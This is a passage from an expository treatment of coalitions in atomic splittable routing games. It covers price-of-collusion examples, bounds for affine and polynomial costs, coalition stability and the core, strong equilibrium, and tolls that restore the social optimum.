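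$$1 + \frac{d}{2}\cdot\frac{s(1-s)}{1+s}.$$

This ratio is largest at $s = \sqrt2 - 1$, where it is about $1 + 0.086\,d$. For a shared road of degree $d = 4$, the increase is about 34 per cent. If the degree can be arbitrarily large, the price of collusion has no upper limit.

### A coalition that shifts its congestion onto others

In the previous example the coalition harmed only itself. Cominetti and colleagues give another example, in which a coalition gains at the expense of others. It has three roads, with travel costs $x$, $x$ and $2x$. A first group with a traffic of 2 can take road 1 or road 2, and a second group with a traffic of 3 can take road 2 or road 3.

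When everyone chooses individually, the first group takes road 1 and the second splits, with 2 units on road 2 and 1 on road 3. Every road costs 2, so the social cost is 10. This allocation is also the social optimum, because all the costs are proportional to traffic.

Suppose each group now forms a coalition. The first has a marginal cost of $2 + 2 = 4$ on road 1 but only 2 on road 2, where it has no traffic of its own to delay. It therefore moves some traffic to road 2. The second coalition has a marginal cost of 4 on both its roads, so it would have stayed where it was if the first had not moved. If the first coalition sends $u$ by road 2 and the second sends $v$, equal marginal costs require

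$$2(2-u) = 2u + v, \qquad u + 2v = 4(3-v).$$

The solution is $u = 12/23$ and $v = 44/23$, or about 0.52 and 1.91. Road 2 carries 2.43 units instead of 2. The first coalition's cost falls from 4 to 3.46, while the second's rises from 6 to 7.02.

We can find which of the two coalitions causes the harm by solving the same equations with plain costs instead of marginal costs for any group that does not form a coalition.

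| Coalitions | First group's cost | Second group's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Second group only | 4.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| First group only | 3.40 | 7.09 | 10.50 |
| Both groups | 3.46 | 7.02 | 10.48 |

The first group's coalition causes the entire increase in travel cost. Once it exists, the second group can reverse a little of that increase by forming its own. The increase occurs only because the two groups have different endpoints, since coalitions with common endpoints make no difference when costs are proportional to traffic.

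### When existing coalitions merge

The comparison so far has been with a Wardrop equilibrium. A regulator deciding whether two haulage firms may merge needs to compare traffic before and after the merger, because each firm already chooses routes jointly for its own lorries. The merger might raise the social cost even if that cost is lower both before and after it than at the Wardrop equilibrium.

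In the three-road example, suppose the first group starts as two coalitions of size 1 and the second group is a single coalition of size 3. If the two smaller coalitions merge, the social cost rises from 10.22 to 10.48. Their combined cost falls from 3.52 to 3.46, so they have a reason to merge, but the larger coalition's cost rises from 6.70 to 7.02.

Mergers can also raise the social cost when everyone has the same origin and destination. Huang's *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* shows this with examples that lack one of the two conditions in the previous section's theorem on mergers, which are affine costs and a well-designed network.

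*Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* also includes a proof that series-parallel networks are well-designed, meaning that the optimal traffic on a road never falls as total traffic grows. Suppose that total traffic grows but the optimum puts less of it on some road. A series-parallel network must then contain two parallel pieces with the same endpoints, one that loses traffic overall and one that gains it. The first piece contains a route on which every road loses traffic, and the second a route on which every road gains it. The old optimum used the first route, so the marginal cost to society was no higher there than on the second. That cost has since fallen along the first route and risen along the second, so it is now lower on the first. But the new optimum uses the second route, so the marginal cost there can be no higher than on the first, which is a contradiction.

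An example with three parallel roads shows why affine costs matter. Road A costs nothing until its traffic reaches 19, and then its cost rises by 2 for each further unit, with the corner in the cost function slightly rounded. Road B costs $2x+2$ when its traffic is $x$, and road C always costs 10. One large coalition has 12 units of traffic, and two smaller ones have 5 each.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
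|---|---|---|
| Large coalition on roads A, B and C | 9, 2 and 1 | 10, 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Smaller coalitions on roads A, B and C | 10, 0 and 0 | 9, 1 and 0 |
| Cost of road B | 6 | 7 |
| Large coalition's total cost | 22 | 15.5 |
| Smaller coalitions' combined cost | 0 | 7 |
| Social cost | 22 | 22.5 |

Road A carries almost exactly 19 units in both equilibria and its cost is almost zero, but the slope of its cost function differs between the two. Before the merger the slope is 10/9, so the large coalition, which has 9 units on road A, has a marginal cost of 10 on all three roads. Each smaller coalition has a marginal cost of only 5.6 on road A and stays there. Once merged, the smaller coalitions would have a marginal cost of 11.1 on road A if they all stayed, so they send one unit by road B.

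As traffic on road A eases, the slope falls to 1 and the large coalition can increase its traffic there to 10 units at the same marginal cost. This replaces all the traffic that the others have withdrawn. If road A's cost were a straight line, the slope would not change, and the large coalition would replace only half of that traffic. Road A would then be less crowded, which is how a merger usually saves travel time. With the corner, the net effect is to move half a unit from road C to road B, where it adds more to the social cost.

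The merged coalition has a travel cost of 7, whereas its two parts had none. Both equilibria are still far better than the Wardrop equilibrium, in which each traveller's cost would be 4 and the social cost would be 88. The merger undoes only a small part of the saving from the separate coalitions.

No such example is possible with two parallel roads. Wan proves that when coalitions, individuals or both merge into one coalition there, neither the social cost nor any outsider's cost rises. The combined cost of those who merge may still rise. In the running example, suppose one coalition has half the traffic and two others have a quarter each. If the two smaller ones merge, the social cost falls from 8.71 to 8.45, but their combined cost rises from 4.12 to 4.23. They now send more traffic by the slow road 1, and the other coalition responds by sending more by road 2.

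### A bound for every network with affine costs

The travel cost of the Wardrop equilibrium is at least that of the social optimum, so an upper bound on the price of anarchy with coalitions is also an upper bound on the price of collusion. Cominetti and colleagues derive such a bound from the variational inequality, using an argument much like the proof of the 4/3 bound for individuals.

Let $x$ be an equilibrium with coalitions and $y$ the social optimum. The coalitions' inequality says that

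$$\sum_a\sum_k \bigl[c_a(x_a) + x_a^k c_a'(x_a)\bigr](y_a^k - x_a^k) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Adding the left side to the social cost $C(x)$ can only increase it, so

$$C(x) \;\le\; \sum_a \Bigl[\,y_a\,c_a(x_a) + c_a'(x_a)\sum_k x_a^k\,(y_a^k - x_a^k)\Bigr].$$

For individuals the last term is absent. For coalitions, let $z$ be the largest amount of traffic that any one of them has on road $a$. Then $\sum_k x_a^k y_a^k$ is at most $z y_a$, and $\sum_k (x_a^k)^2$ is at least $z^2$. The inner sum is therefore at most $z y_a - z^2$, which is never more than $y_a^2/4$. This gives

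$$C(x) \;\le\; C(y) + \sum_a \Bigl[\,y_a\bigl(c_a(x_a) - c_a(y_a)\bigr) + \tfrac14\,y_a^2\,c_a'(x_a)\Bigr].$$

If $c_a(x) = \alpha x + \beta$, the bracket is $\alpha\bigl(x_a y_a - \tfrac34 y_a^2\bigr)$. Its largest value, at $y_a = \tfrac23 x_a$, is $\alpha x_a^2/3$, which is at most a third of the road's cost $x_a c_a(x_a)$. Hence $C(x) \le C(y) + C(x)/3$, or

$$C(x) \;\le\; \tfrac32\,C(y).$$

The bound holds for any network, any endpoints and any mixture of coalitions and individuals. So with affine costs, coalitions can raise the worst ratio from 4/3 to at most 3/2, and they can never raise the social cost by more than half. The example with private roads of 1.9 and 2.8 has a ratio of $3.89/2.90$, or 1.341, which is above 4/3. Adjusting the two constants increases this to 1.343. Cominetti and colleagues calculate that the ratio in the adjusted example still exceeds 4/3 if 94 or more equal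 coalitions replace the individuals.

With only $K$ coalitions and no individuals, the bound is lower. The derivation above ignored the traffic of every coalition but the largest. The others' squares are smallest when they all have the same traffic on the road, and including them replaces $y_a^2/4$ by

$$\frac{y_a^2}{4} - \frac{(x_a - y_a/2)^2}{K}.$$

For affine costs this leads to

$$\frac{C(x)}{C(y)} \;\le\; \frac{3K+1}{2K+2}.$$

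The bound is 1 for a single coalition, 7/6 for two and 4/3 for five, and it approaches 3/2 as $K$ grows. The three-road example with two coalitions has a ratio of 1.048, well below 7/6. A shorter argument using the potential function for affine costs gives a weaker bound of $2K/(K+1)$, which is 4/3 for two coalitions and approaches 2.

### Concentration among coalitions with common endpoints

If all coalitions have the same origin and destination, the bound can take account of how unequal they are. Economists measure the concentration of a market by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, and the US Federal Trade Commission uses it to evaluate mergers. For coalitions with traffic $d_k$ out of a total $D$, it is

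$$H = \sum_k \Bigl(\frac{d_k}{D}\Bigr)^2.$$

The index is 1 for a single coalition, $1/K$ for $K$ equal ones and close to 0 when all are tiny.

The variational inequality allows any division of the optimal traffic $y$ among the coalitions that gives each a feasible flow. With common endpoints, one can give each coalition the share $d_k/D$ of the optimal traffic on every road. Since $x_a^k y_a^k - (x_a^k)^2$ is at most $(y_a^k)^2/4$, the inner sum is then at most $H y_a^2/4$ instead of $y_a^2/4$. For affine costs the rest of the calculation gives

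$$\frac{C(x)}{C(y)} \;\le\; \frac{4-H}{3-H}.$$

This bound equals 4/3, the value for individual travellers, when $H = 0$ and rises to 3/2 when $H = 1$. It stays close to 4/3 when every coalition is small, because $H$ never exceeds the largest coalition's share. Near $H = 1$ the bound is too high, since a single coalition of all travellers reaches the optimum. The formula therefore does not show that traffic is worse in a more concentrated market, only that the bound on how bad it can be is weaker.

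On the two roads of the running example, two equal coalitions have $H = 1/2$, a bound of 1.40 and an actual ratio of 1.02. If one coalition contains half the travellers and the rest choose routes individually, $H = 1/4$, the bound is 1.36 and the actual ratio is 1.07. The earlier theorems give a better bound of 4/3 for parallel roads, so the formula matters mainly for unequal coalitions on networks that are not series-parallel.

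### Steeper costs

For a road with cost $x^d$, write $u$ for the ratio $y_a/x_a$ of optimal to equilibrium traffic. The bracket in the general bound, divided by the road's cost at equilibrium, is

$$u - u^{d+1} + \frac{d}{4}\,u^2.$$

If $\omega$ is the largest value of this expression, the price of anarchy is at most $1/(1-\omega)$. This bound is 2.564 for quadratic costs ($\omega = 0.610$) and 7.826 for cubic costs ($\omega = 0.872$). (One passage of the paper misprints 2.564 as 2.464.) The same bounds hold for all polynomials of these degrees with nonnegative coefficients, because one can replace a road with a chain of roads, one for each term. At degree 4, $\omega$ exceeds 1 and the argument gives no bound.

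Harks (2010), in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow*, repaired the argument by giving the optimum an adjustable weight $\lambda$. He looks for an inequality of the form

$$C(x) \;\le\; \lambda\,C(y) + \omega\,C(x),$$

which bounds the price of anarchy by $\lambda/(1-\omega)$. The expression to maximise becomes $u - \lambda u^{d+1} + \tfrac{d}{4}u^2$, so a larger $\lambda$ makes $\omega$ smaller. For degree 4, taking $\lambda = 2.36$ gives $\omega = 0.8$ and a bound of 11.8, where the original argument had none. The best choice of $\lambda$ lowers this to 11.09.

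For $d \ge 2$ the best bound has a closed form. At the best $\lambda$, small changes in $\lambda$ leave $\lambda/(1-\omega)$ unchanged, which requires $1-\omega = \lambda u^{d+1}$ at the maximising $u$. Hence $1 - u - \tfrac{d}{4}u^2 = 0$, and the bound is

$$\frac{1}{u^{d+1}} = \Bigl(\frac{1+\sqrt{d+1}}{2}\Bigr)^{d+1}.$$

With $d = 1$ the formula gives 1.46, Harks's bound for costs proportional to traffic. This bound does not cover affine costs with a constant term, because a road of constant cost requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1. The best bound this method can give for affine costs is therefore 3/2.

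Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, proved that no method can lower these bounds. Their guarantee depends on the set of cost functions that a network may use, and it is the best possible for every set that meets some mild conditions. In particular, some networks with affine costs have ratios arbitrarily close to 3/2. The guarantee also covers correlated equilibria, in which each coalition receives a private recommendation from a common lottery and cannot gain by departing from it.

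The table compares these values with the price of anarchy for individuals. Its third column gives the worst ratio when a coalition and a group of individuals, each with one unit of traffic, share a road of cost $x^d$ and also have private roads of constant cost.

| Degree $d$ | Individuals | One shared road, with a coalition | Bound of Cominetti and colleagues | Worst case with coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
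| 1 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.56 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 7.83 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 | – | 11.09 |

The price of anarchy for individuals grows roughly as $d/\ln d$, and in the example with one shared road it grows at least in proportion to $d$. The worst case with coalitions grows faster than exponentially and passes 4,700 at degree $d = 10$. For the Bureau of Public Roads formula with its usual exponent of 4, the worst case is 11.09, a guarantee too weak to be of much practical use to planners.

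Without a limit on the degree, two coalitions are enough to make the ratio arbitrarily large. In Harks's example, the first coalition sends $M$ units over a shared road whose cost is 0 up to traffic $M$ and then rises by 1 per additional unit. The second coalition has one unit of traffic, which can use the shared road or a private road of cost 1. At the optimum, the second coalition uses the private road, so the first coalition has zero cost and the social cost is 1. At equilibrium, the second coalition sends half its traffic over the shared road, where its marginal cost is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Each of the first coalition's $M$ units then has cost $\tfrac12$, and the social cost is $M/2 + 3/4$.

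The social cost would be even higher without coalitions. If everyone chose individually, all of the second group would take the shared road and everyone's travel cost would be 1, for a social cost of $M + 1$. With $M = 100$, the social cost is 1 at the optimum, 50.75 with the two coalitions and 101 with individuals. The price of collusion is therefore about a half, even though the price of anarchy is very large.

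Roughgarden and Tardos proved that a Wardrop equilibrium never costs more than the optimum for twice as much traffic. Cominetti and colleagues show that no fixed multiple of the traffic gives the same guarantee for equilibria with coalitions if all increasing, convex costs are allowed. The factor of two already fails for some polynomial costs of degree 26. For affine costs, a third more traffic is enough, so a planner could compensate for the lack of coordination among any set of coalitions with a fairly modest increase in road capacity.

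### Typical and worst traffic

All these bounds are for the worst combination of network and amount of traffic. Roads change slowly while traffic varies from hour to hour, so it is useful to know how the ratio behaves on a given network. Brun and Doncel, in *On the Inefficiency of Atomic Splittable Routing Games over Parallel Links*, study this for parallel roads of two types, with travel costs $c_1\varphi(x)$ and $c_2\varphi(x)$, where $c_2 > c_1$. The function $\varphi$ must satisfy several technical conditions, which hold for $e^{\nu x}$ with $\nu > 0$ and for $(1+x)^m$ with $m \ge 2$.

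Brun and Prabhu showed earlier that, for a given total traffic, the social cost is highest when all coalitions have the same size. Brun and Doncel then vary the total. In light traffic, both the coalitions and the optimal routing use only the low-cost roads, so the ratio of the coalitions' social cost to the optimal cost is 1. As traffic grows, the ratio rises because the optimal routing begins to use the high-cost roads while the coalitions still use only the low-cost ones. It peaks when the coalitions are about to start using the high-cost roads too, then falls.

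In one example, five coalitions share one low-cost road and nine roads that cost ten times as much. With $\varphi(x) = e^x$, the optimal routing starts to use the high-cost roads when total traffic reaches 1.42, but the coalitions don't use them until it reaches 1.97. At that point the ratio of the coalitions' total cost to the optimal cost peaks at 1.21. With $\varphi(x) = (1+x)^4$, the peak is 1.18. On a network of four roads that all differ in cost, the ratio has several smaller peaks, one each time the coalitions start to use another road, and the coalitions' total cost stays within about 5 per cent of the optimum.

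The two roads in the running example have a different kind of cost function, but the ratio follows the same pattern. The table gives the social cost divided by the optimal social cost.

| Total traffic | Individuals | Two equal coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 2.00 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

Road 1 comes into use at a total traffic of 0.45 in the optimum, 0.60 with two equal coalitions and 0.90 when travellers choose individually. Each ratio peaks when road 1 first comes into use in that case. The running example has a total traffic of 1, which is close to the peak for individuals, so coalitions look more useful in the example than they would on the same roads in lighter or heavier traffic.

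Brun and Doncel also identify the worst kind of network. The peak is higher when a smaller proportion of the roads is low-cost, so the worst network has one low-cost road and many high-cost ones. For $\varphi(x) = e^{\nu x}$, the price of anarchy with $K$ coalitions is then at least $K/(1+\ln K)$ as the number of roads grows. For five coalitions this bound is 1.92, well above the 1.21 in their example. They conclude that the price of anarchy is "probably an overly pessimistic performance measure", because the worst case requires both a very uneven network and a particular level of traffic. They cite Monnot and colleagues, who found that the route choices of student commuters in Singapore were close to optimal.

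Their theorem covers only parallel roads, on which coalitions never raise the social cost above its Wardrop value. In the examples of Cominetti and colleagues, coalitions raise the social cost because groups with different endpoints share some roads but not others, as they do in any city. Neither the worst-case bounds nor the results on parallel roads show how often real networks combine those conditions with coalitions large enough to matter.

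## Which coalitions would form and last

Every equilibrium so far assumes that coalition membership is fixed in advance. On the two roads with costs $x+10$ and $10x+1$, a coalition of half the travellers lowers its members' average cost from 10.09 without a coalition to 9.36, but lowers outsiders' cost further, to 8.27. If everyone joins, the average cost is 8.25, but a single member who left would have a cost of only 6. Travellers may therefore prefer to stay out while others join.

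### The incentive to leave

Two inequalities of Wan's show that this gap between members and outsiders appears on parallel roads whenever a coalition changes the traffic at all. Individuals use only the lowest-cost roads, so a coalition's average cost can't be lower than theirs. If a lone coalition's average equalled theirs, all its members would also be on the lowest-cost roads. Every road in use would then have the same cost, and no unused road would have a lower one. This is Wardrop's first principle, so the traffic would be the same as without the coalition.

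If several coalitions change the traffic from the Wardrop equilibrium, the largest always has a longer average travel time than the individuals, because it uses every road that has become slower. A smaller coalition may avoid this gap. For example, a second coalition with less than a fifth of the travellers avoids it when the first has half.

Which members want to leave depends on how they share their costs. In the coalition of half the travellers, members on road 1 have a travel cost of 10.27 and would save 2 by leaving, while those on road 2 already have a cost of 8.27 and would gain nothing by leaving. If side payments or rotation bring everyone's cost to 9.36, every member would save 1.09 by leaving. A single departure has no noticeable effect on traffic, so it would not reduce this saving. A large group can also gain by leaving. If a quarter of all travellers left the coalition of everyone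 and travelled as individuals, their cost would be 7.14 each, and the average for those who stayed would rise to 8.81.

If members keep leaving, the coalition shrinks to a tenth of the travellers, where members and outsiders have the same travel cost, 10.09, and membership makes no difference. The members could agree to disband as soon as anybody leaves. Each would then stay, because leaving would raise their travel cost from 9.36 to 10.09. But the threat is hard to believe, since the remaining members would lose by carrying it out.

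The coalition as a whole would not gain from losing members. If a fifth of the members of the coalition of one half left, the travel cost would be 8.73 for each leaver and 9.58 for each remaining member. The average over the original group would rise slightly, from 9.36 to 9.41. A binding contract would therefore benefit the group, though each member would prefer to be the only one exempt from it.

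### When the other half organises

Suppose half the travellers already form a coalition. If the other half forms one too, its average cost rises from 8.27 to 8.45, while the first coalition's falls from 9.36 to 8.45. The second half can use the faster road freely while unorganised, and it gives up part of that advantage by organising.

Wan also works out what happens if only some of the second half organise. Let $T$ be the size of the second coalition, so that $\tfrac12 - T$ of the travellers remain individuals. Up to $T = 1/5$ nothing changes. Above that, the average cost over the whole second half, organised or not, is

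$$8.25 + \tfrac{400}{99}\,(T - 0.275)^2.$$

The table follows from this formula and the equilibrium conditions.

| Part of the second half that organises | Its organised members | Its individuals | Second half overall | First coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 9.36 |
| 55% | 8.42 | 8.05 | 8.25 | 9.17 |
| 70% | 8.47 | 7.82 | 8.27 | 8.95 |
| 80% | 8.47 | 7.67 | 8.31 | 8.80 |
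| 100% | 8.45 | – | 8.45 | 8.45 |

When the second coalition moves some members to road 1, the first coalition moves half as many of its own off it. The second half of the travellers does best as a whole if 55 per cent of them organise, but the gain is only about 0.02 on a journey of 8.27. If more than 70 per cent organise, that half would be better off with no organisation at all.

Even at 55 per cent, the organised members are worse off than if nobody in their half had organised, and the benefit goes to those who stayed out. If those individuals each paid about 0.20 to the organised members, everyone in the second half would end up at 8.25. Without such payments, nobody has a reason to volunteer, and this remains true as the coalition grows. Once the second coalition has 80 per cent of its half, further recruits lower its average cost, but each recruit gives up a journey of 7.67 or less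 for one of about 8.47.

When the second half fully organises, the first coalition's travel cost falls by 0.91 per member and the second's rises by 0.18. A per-member payment between these amounts from the first coalition to the second would leave both groups better off on average, but the second coalition would still have to keep its members, each of whom could leave and travel at a cost of 7.36.

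### Splitting up on purpose

Two existing coalitions may do better by breaking up. In *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, Wan considers a player who hands parts of her traffic to deputies. Each deputy minimises the cost of his own part, and she bears the combined cost. A haulage firm might do this by letting each depot plan its own routes.

Splitting a coalition can help its members for the same reason that a merger can hurt them. If one of two coalitions of size 1/2 splits into two of size 1/4, its members' average cost falls from 8.45 to 8.25, while the other coalition's rises to 9.17.

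Wan proves that on two roads a coalition can do as well as any split allows by keeping some members together and releasing the rest as individuals. Here it would keep 55 per cent of its members, as in the table above. That produces the same road totals as the two quarters, so 8.25 is the lowest average it can reach by splitting. Wan also shows that the coalition would have the same average if it could commit to its routes before the others chose theirs.

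A coalition that is small compared with the others gains nothing by splitting, because its members use the faster road anyway. A large coalition that faces only individuals or very small coalitions does best to stay whole, because none of them is big enough to replace the traffic it would withdraw from the slow road.

Wan leaves open what happens when all coalitions may split at once, but the simplest case is easy to calculate. In this case, each of the two coalitions can either stay whole or split into two quarters. The table gives the first coalition's average cost, followed by the second's.

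| | Second stays whole | Second splits |
|---|---|---|
| First stays whole | 8.45, 8.45 | 9.17, 8.25 |
| First splits | 8.25, 9.17 | 8.91, 8.91 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each coalition does better by splitting, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off when both split than when neither does. So even a coalition that can keep all its members by contract may not want to act as a single unit.

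### What a coalition can guarantee itself

Whether to leave an agreement depends on what the others will do afterwards. Blocq and Orda (2013), in *Coalitions in Routing Games*, take the most pessimistic view. They study network users who each control a divisible amount of traffic and can make binding agreements. They value a coalition by the lowest cost it can achieve after everyone outside it has chosen routes to do it as much harm as possible. The outsiders they have in mind include hackers and rival firms, and also users who don't know how to minimise their own costs.

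On parallel roads, with the usual total travel cost, they find that the most harmful outsiders behave exactly like individuals who care only about their own journeys. Outsiders hurt the coalition most by crowding the roads with the lowest travel cost, which such individuals do anyway. On the two roads, a coalition of half the travellers can therefore guarantee itself an average cost of 9.36, the same as at the composite equilibrium. Since a lone coalition's average cost falls as it grows, larger coalitions can guarantee themselves lower average costs.

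The core, a standard solution concept for such agreements, is the set of cost allocations that all users can achieve together and that no coalition could leave with a guarantee of lower cost for every member. Blocq and Orda prove that on parallel roads the core always contains the proportional allocation, in which each user splits its traffic among the roads in the same proportions as the social optimum. All users then have the same average cost, which is 8.25 in the two-road example. No smaller coalition can guarantee itself a lower average, so at least one of its members would not gain by withdrawing.

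Other ways of dividing the optimal traffic can fall outside the core. Suppose two users have half the traffic each, and one takes road 1 at a cost of 10.5 while the other takes road 2 at a cost of 6. The traffic is optimal, but the first user could guarantee itself a cost of 9.36 alone and would withdraw. A division of the optimal traffic is in the core only if neither user's cost is above 9.36, which means that neither user's cost is below 7.14.

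Being in the core is a weak form of stability. An agreement outside the core is unlikely to last, because some group could do better by leaving, whatever the others did. But even a core agreement may collapse if members who leave expect the others to keep cooperating. For example, a commuter who left the coalition of everyone would have a travel cost of 10.09 in the worst case, but 6 if the rest stayed together.

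Which coalitions of large users would form and last can depend on how far ahead the users look. Suppose three equal fleets have agreed on the social optimum, at 8.25 each, and one considers leaving.

| What the other two fleets do | Leaver's average cost | Others' average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay together | 7.64 | 8.86 |
| Separate | 8.71 | 8.71 |
| Try to harm the leaver | 9.72 | – |

A fleet that leaves the coalition gains only if the other two stay together, but once it leaves, they would do better to separate. A fleet that foresees this has no reason to leave. Commuters have no similar deterrent, because one commuter's departure gives the rest no reason to break up.

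### Choosing one agreement from the core

The core usually contains many agreements, and the nucleolus is a way to select among them. A coalition's excess is its cost under a proposed agreement minus the cost it can guarantee itself, and it measures how dissatisfied the coalition is. The nucleolus is the agreement that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. For total travel costs, Blocq and Orda measure the excess per unit of traffic. They prove that the nucleolus lies in the core on parallel roads, and that for users of equal size it is the proportional allocation.

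When users differ in size, the nucleolus gives the larger one a lower cost. If two users have 60 and 40 per cent of the traffic on the two roads, they can guarantee themselves costs of 9.14 and 9.58. The nucleolus lowers both costs by the same amount, about 1.07, to 8.08 and 8.51. The proportional allocation would give both users a cost of 8.25.

These results require all users to have the same cost function for each road. Blocq and Orda construct an example with two users, one of whom has an extremely high cost on the second road. Proportional division sends part of that user's traffic there, and the resulting allocation is not in the core.

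They also study bottleneck costs, where a user's cost is that of the worst link it uses and the social cost is that of the worst link in use. In a wireless network, the worst link may be the one whose battery will run out first. With these costs, every optimal traffic pattern is in the core, on any network with a common origin and destination. A larger coalition can guarantee itself a cost at least as low as a smaller one can, so no coalition can guarantee all its members less than the optimal cost, which is the most that anyone bears at the optimum. The result still holds if outsiders merely act in their own interest. On the two roads, making the worse road as good as possible requires equal costs, which is the Wardrop equilibrium, so there is nothing to negotiate.

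The nucleolus for bottleneck costs is either optimal for everybody or worse than the optimum only for the smallest user. In one example, two users with 2 and 20 units of traffic share two equal routes and a direct link, whose cost is 11 when empty and rises by 1 for each unit on it. At the optimum the link is empty and both users have a cost of 11. Without an agreement, the large user can keep its cost to 11.67, so it gains little from agreeing, while the small user's cost could be forced up to at least 16. Sending one unit of the small user's traffic over the direct link lowers the large user's cost to 10.5 and raises the small user's to 12. This counts as an improvement under the nucleolus because it helps the user with less to gain from the agreement. If the two smallest users are the same size, the nucleolus is always optimal.

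### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann's 1959 concept of strong equilibrium assumes that outsiders keep their routes when a group changes its own. A traffic pattern is a strong equilibrium if no group of travellers can change routes together in a way that benefits every member.

A strong equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium among fixed coalitions in two ways. Any group can deviate together, not just the listed coalitions, but the deviation must benefit every member without side payments. A fixed coalition minimises its members' total cost and may make some of them worse off.

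The Wardrop equilibrium on the two roads is strong. If a group changes the traffic, one road becomes busier and its cost rises above 10.09. At least some of the group must have moved to that road, and they would refuse to take part. The coalition of half the travellers leaves this equilibrium only because its coordinator can send some members by road 1, at a cost of 10.27, to benefit the others. A group whose members must all agree, and who can neither pay one another nor take turns, would never leave the Wardrop equilibrium here.

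This can fail on a road network that is only slightly more complicated. Suppose the two roads lead to a junction, and an identical pair leads on from there. At the Wardrop equilibrium, everyone's total is 20.18, or 10.09 on each stretch. If half the travellers took road 1 and then road 2, and the other half did the reverse, everyone's total would fall to $10.5 + 6 = 16.5$, because the two stretches let them take turns within a single journey. The Wardrop equilibrium is therefore not strong, and since any strong equilibrium must also be a Wardrop equilibrium, no strong equilibrium exists.

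*Network structure and strong equilibrium in route selection games* (Holzman and Law-yone, 2003) identified the networks on which this can't happen to indivisible players of equal size with a common origin and destination. These networks, called extension-parallel, are the series-parallel ones in which, whenever two pieces join end to end, at least one is a single road. They include parallel roads but not the two pairs in a row. For every other network, there is some choice of rising costs for which no strong equilibrium exists.

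Two lorries can both gain by coordinating their routes across two origin-destination pairs. Suppose each lorry makes one trip on each pair, and each pair has a quick road and a slow road. The quick road takes 1 unit of time with one lorry on it and 3 with two. The slow road takes 4 with one lorry and at least 4 with two. In the only Nash equilibrium, both lorries take the quick road on both trips, and each travels for 6 units in total. If each lorry took the slow road on a different pair, leaving the quick road there to the other, each would travel for 5.

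Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, prove that on extension-parallel networks every Nash equilibrium is strong if costs never fall as traffic grows, even when players have different origins and destinations. Rosenthal had shown that indivisible players of equal size always have a Nash equilibrium, so on these networks they always have a strong one. *Greediness and Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (2011) shows that if the players on such a network share an origin and destination, they reach a strong equilibrium by choosing in turn, each taking the best route given the choices already made.

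This theorem implies that the even division in the earlier example of four travellers on two identical roads is a strong equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the simulation by Psarou and colleagues, because its traffic lights adapt to demand and can make a route quicker when more vehicles take it.

With bottleneck costs, strong equilibria exist on every network, as Harks, Hoefer and colleagues (2010) note in *Computing Pure Nash and Strong Equilibria in Bottleneck Congestion Games*. Suppose a group changes routes and all its members gain. An outsider can lose only if a member now uses a link on her route, and that link costs no more than the member's new cost. So no outsider's cost can rise as high as the highest cost in the group before the move. In a list of all players' costs from highest to lowest, every such move therefore lowers the first entry that changes. Indivisible players can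 be assigned to routes in only finitely many ways, so the moves must end, and they end at a strong equilibrium. Harks and colleagues also give a method of computing one, which runs in polynomial time when all players have the same origin and destination.

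## Tolls, coalitions that move first, and coalitions that serve everyone

Two coalitions with half the travellers each bring the average cost on the two roads down to 8.45, which is still above the optimum of 8.25. On networks with several origin-destination pairs, coalitions can even raise the social cost. A road authority can correct this with tolls. Alternatively, the coalition can commit to its routes before others choose theirs, or minimise everybody's travel cost instead of only its members'.

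### A toll for the delay a coalition ignores

One more unit of traffic on road $a$ costs society $c_a(x_a) + x_a c_a'(x_a)$, but coalition $k$ counts only $c_a(x_a) + x_a^k c_a'(x_a)$. The difference,

$$(x_a - x_a^k)\,c_a'(x_a),$$

is the delay that the extra unit causes to travellers outside the coalition. Cominetti and colleagues show that if each coalition pays this amount per unit, calculated at the optimal traffic, the social optimum becomes an equilibrium. Each coalition's marginal cost, toll included, then equals the marginal cost to society, and at the optimum no route has a lower marginal cost to society than the routes in use. The tolls do not count towards the social cost, because they only move money from travellers to the authority.

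An individual controls no other traffic, so she pays the usual congestion charge, $x_a c_a'(x_a)$. A coalition of everyone pays nothing. Between these extremes, a larger coalition pays less per vehicle because it already takes into account more of the delay it causes. For example, suppose coalitions of 0.6 and 0.4 share the two roads, with costs $x+10$ on road 1 and $10x+1$ on road 2, and the tolls are meant to make each coalition send half its members by each road. The larger coalition's tolls are 0.2 on road 1 and 2 on road 2, and the smaller one's are 0.3 and 3.

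If there are $K$ equal coalitions, each can have a share $x_a/K$ of the optimal traffic, and all face the same toll, $(1 - 1/K)\,x_a c_a'(x_a)$. With two coalitions, the toll is 0.25 on road 1 and 2.5 on road 2. Each coalition's marginal cost, including the toll, is then $10.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 11$ on road 1 and $6 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 11$ on road 2, so neither has a reason to leave the optimum.

The coalitions may still dislike the scheme. Their average travel cost falls from 8.45 to 8.25, but they also pay an average toll of 1.38. They are better off only if the authority refunds at least 1.17 of that, in a form that does not depend on their choice of routes.

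### One toll for every user

An authority usually cannot tell which coalition a vehicle belongs to, so it needs tolls that are the same for every user. Yang and Zhang (2008), in *Existence of anonymous link tolls for system optimum on networks*, proved that on a network with both individuals and large firms, some set of nonnegative tolls of this kind makes the optimum an equilibrium. Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, independently proved this for coalitions that may have different endpoints and may value time differently. He also showed that the tolls can be found by solving a convex programme.

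Uniform tolls can work because the optimum fixes only the total traffic $h_a$ on each road, not who travels there. Suppose everyone values time equally, and consider the programme

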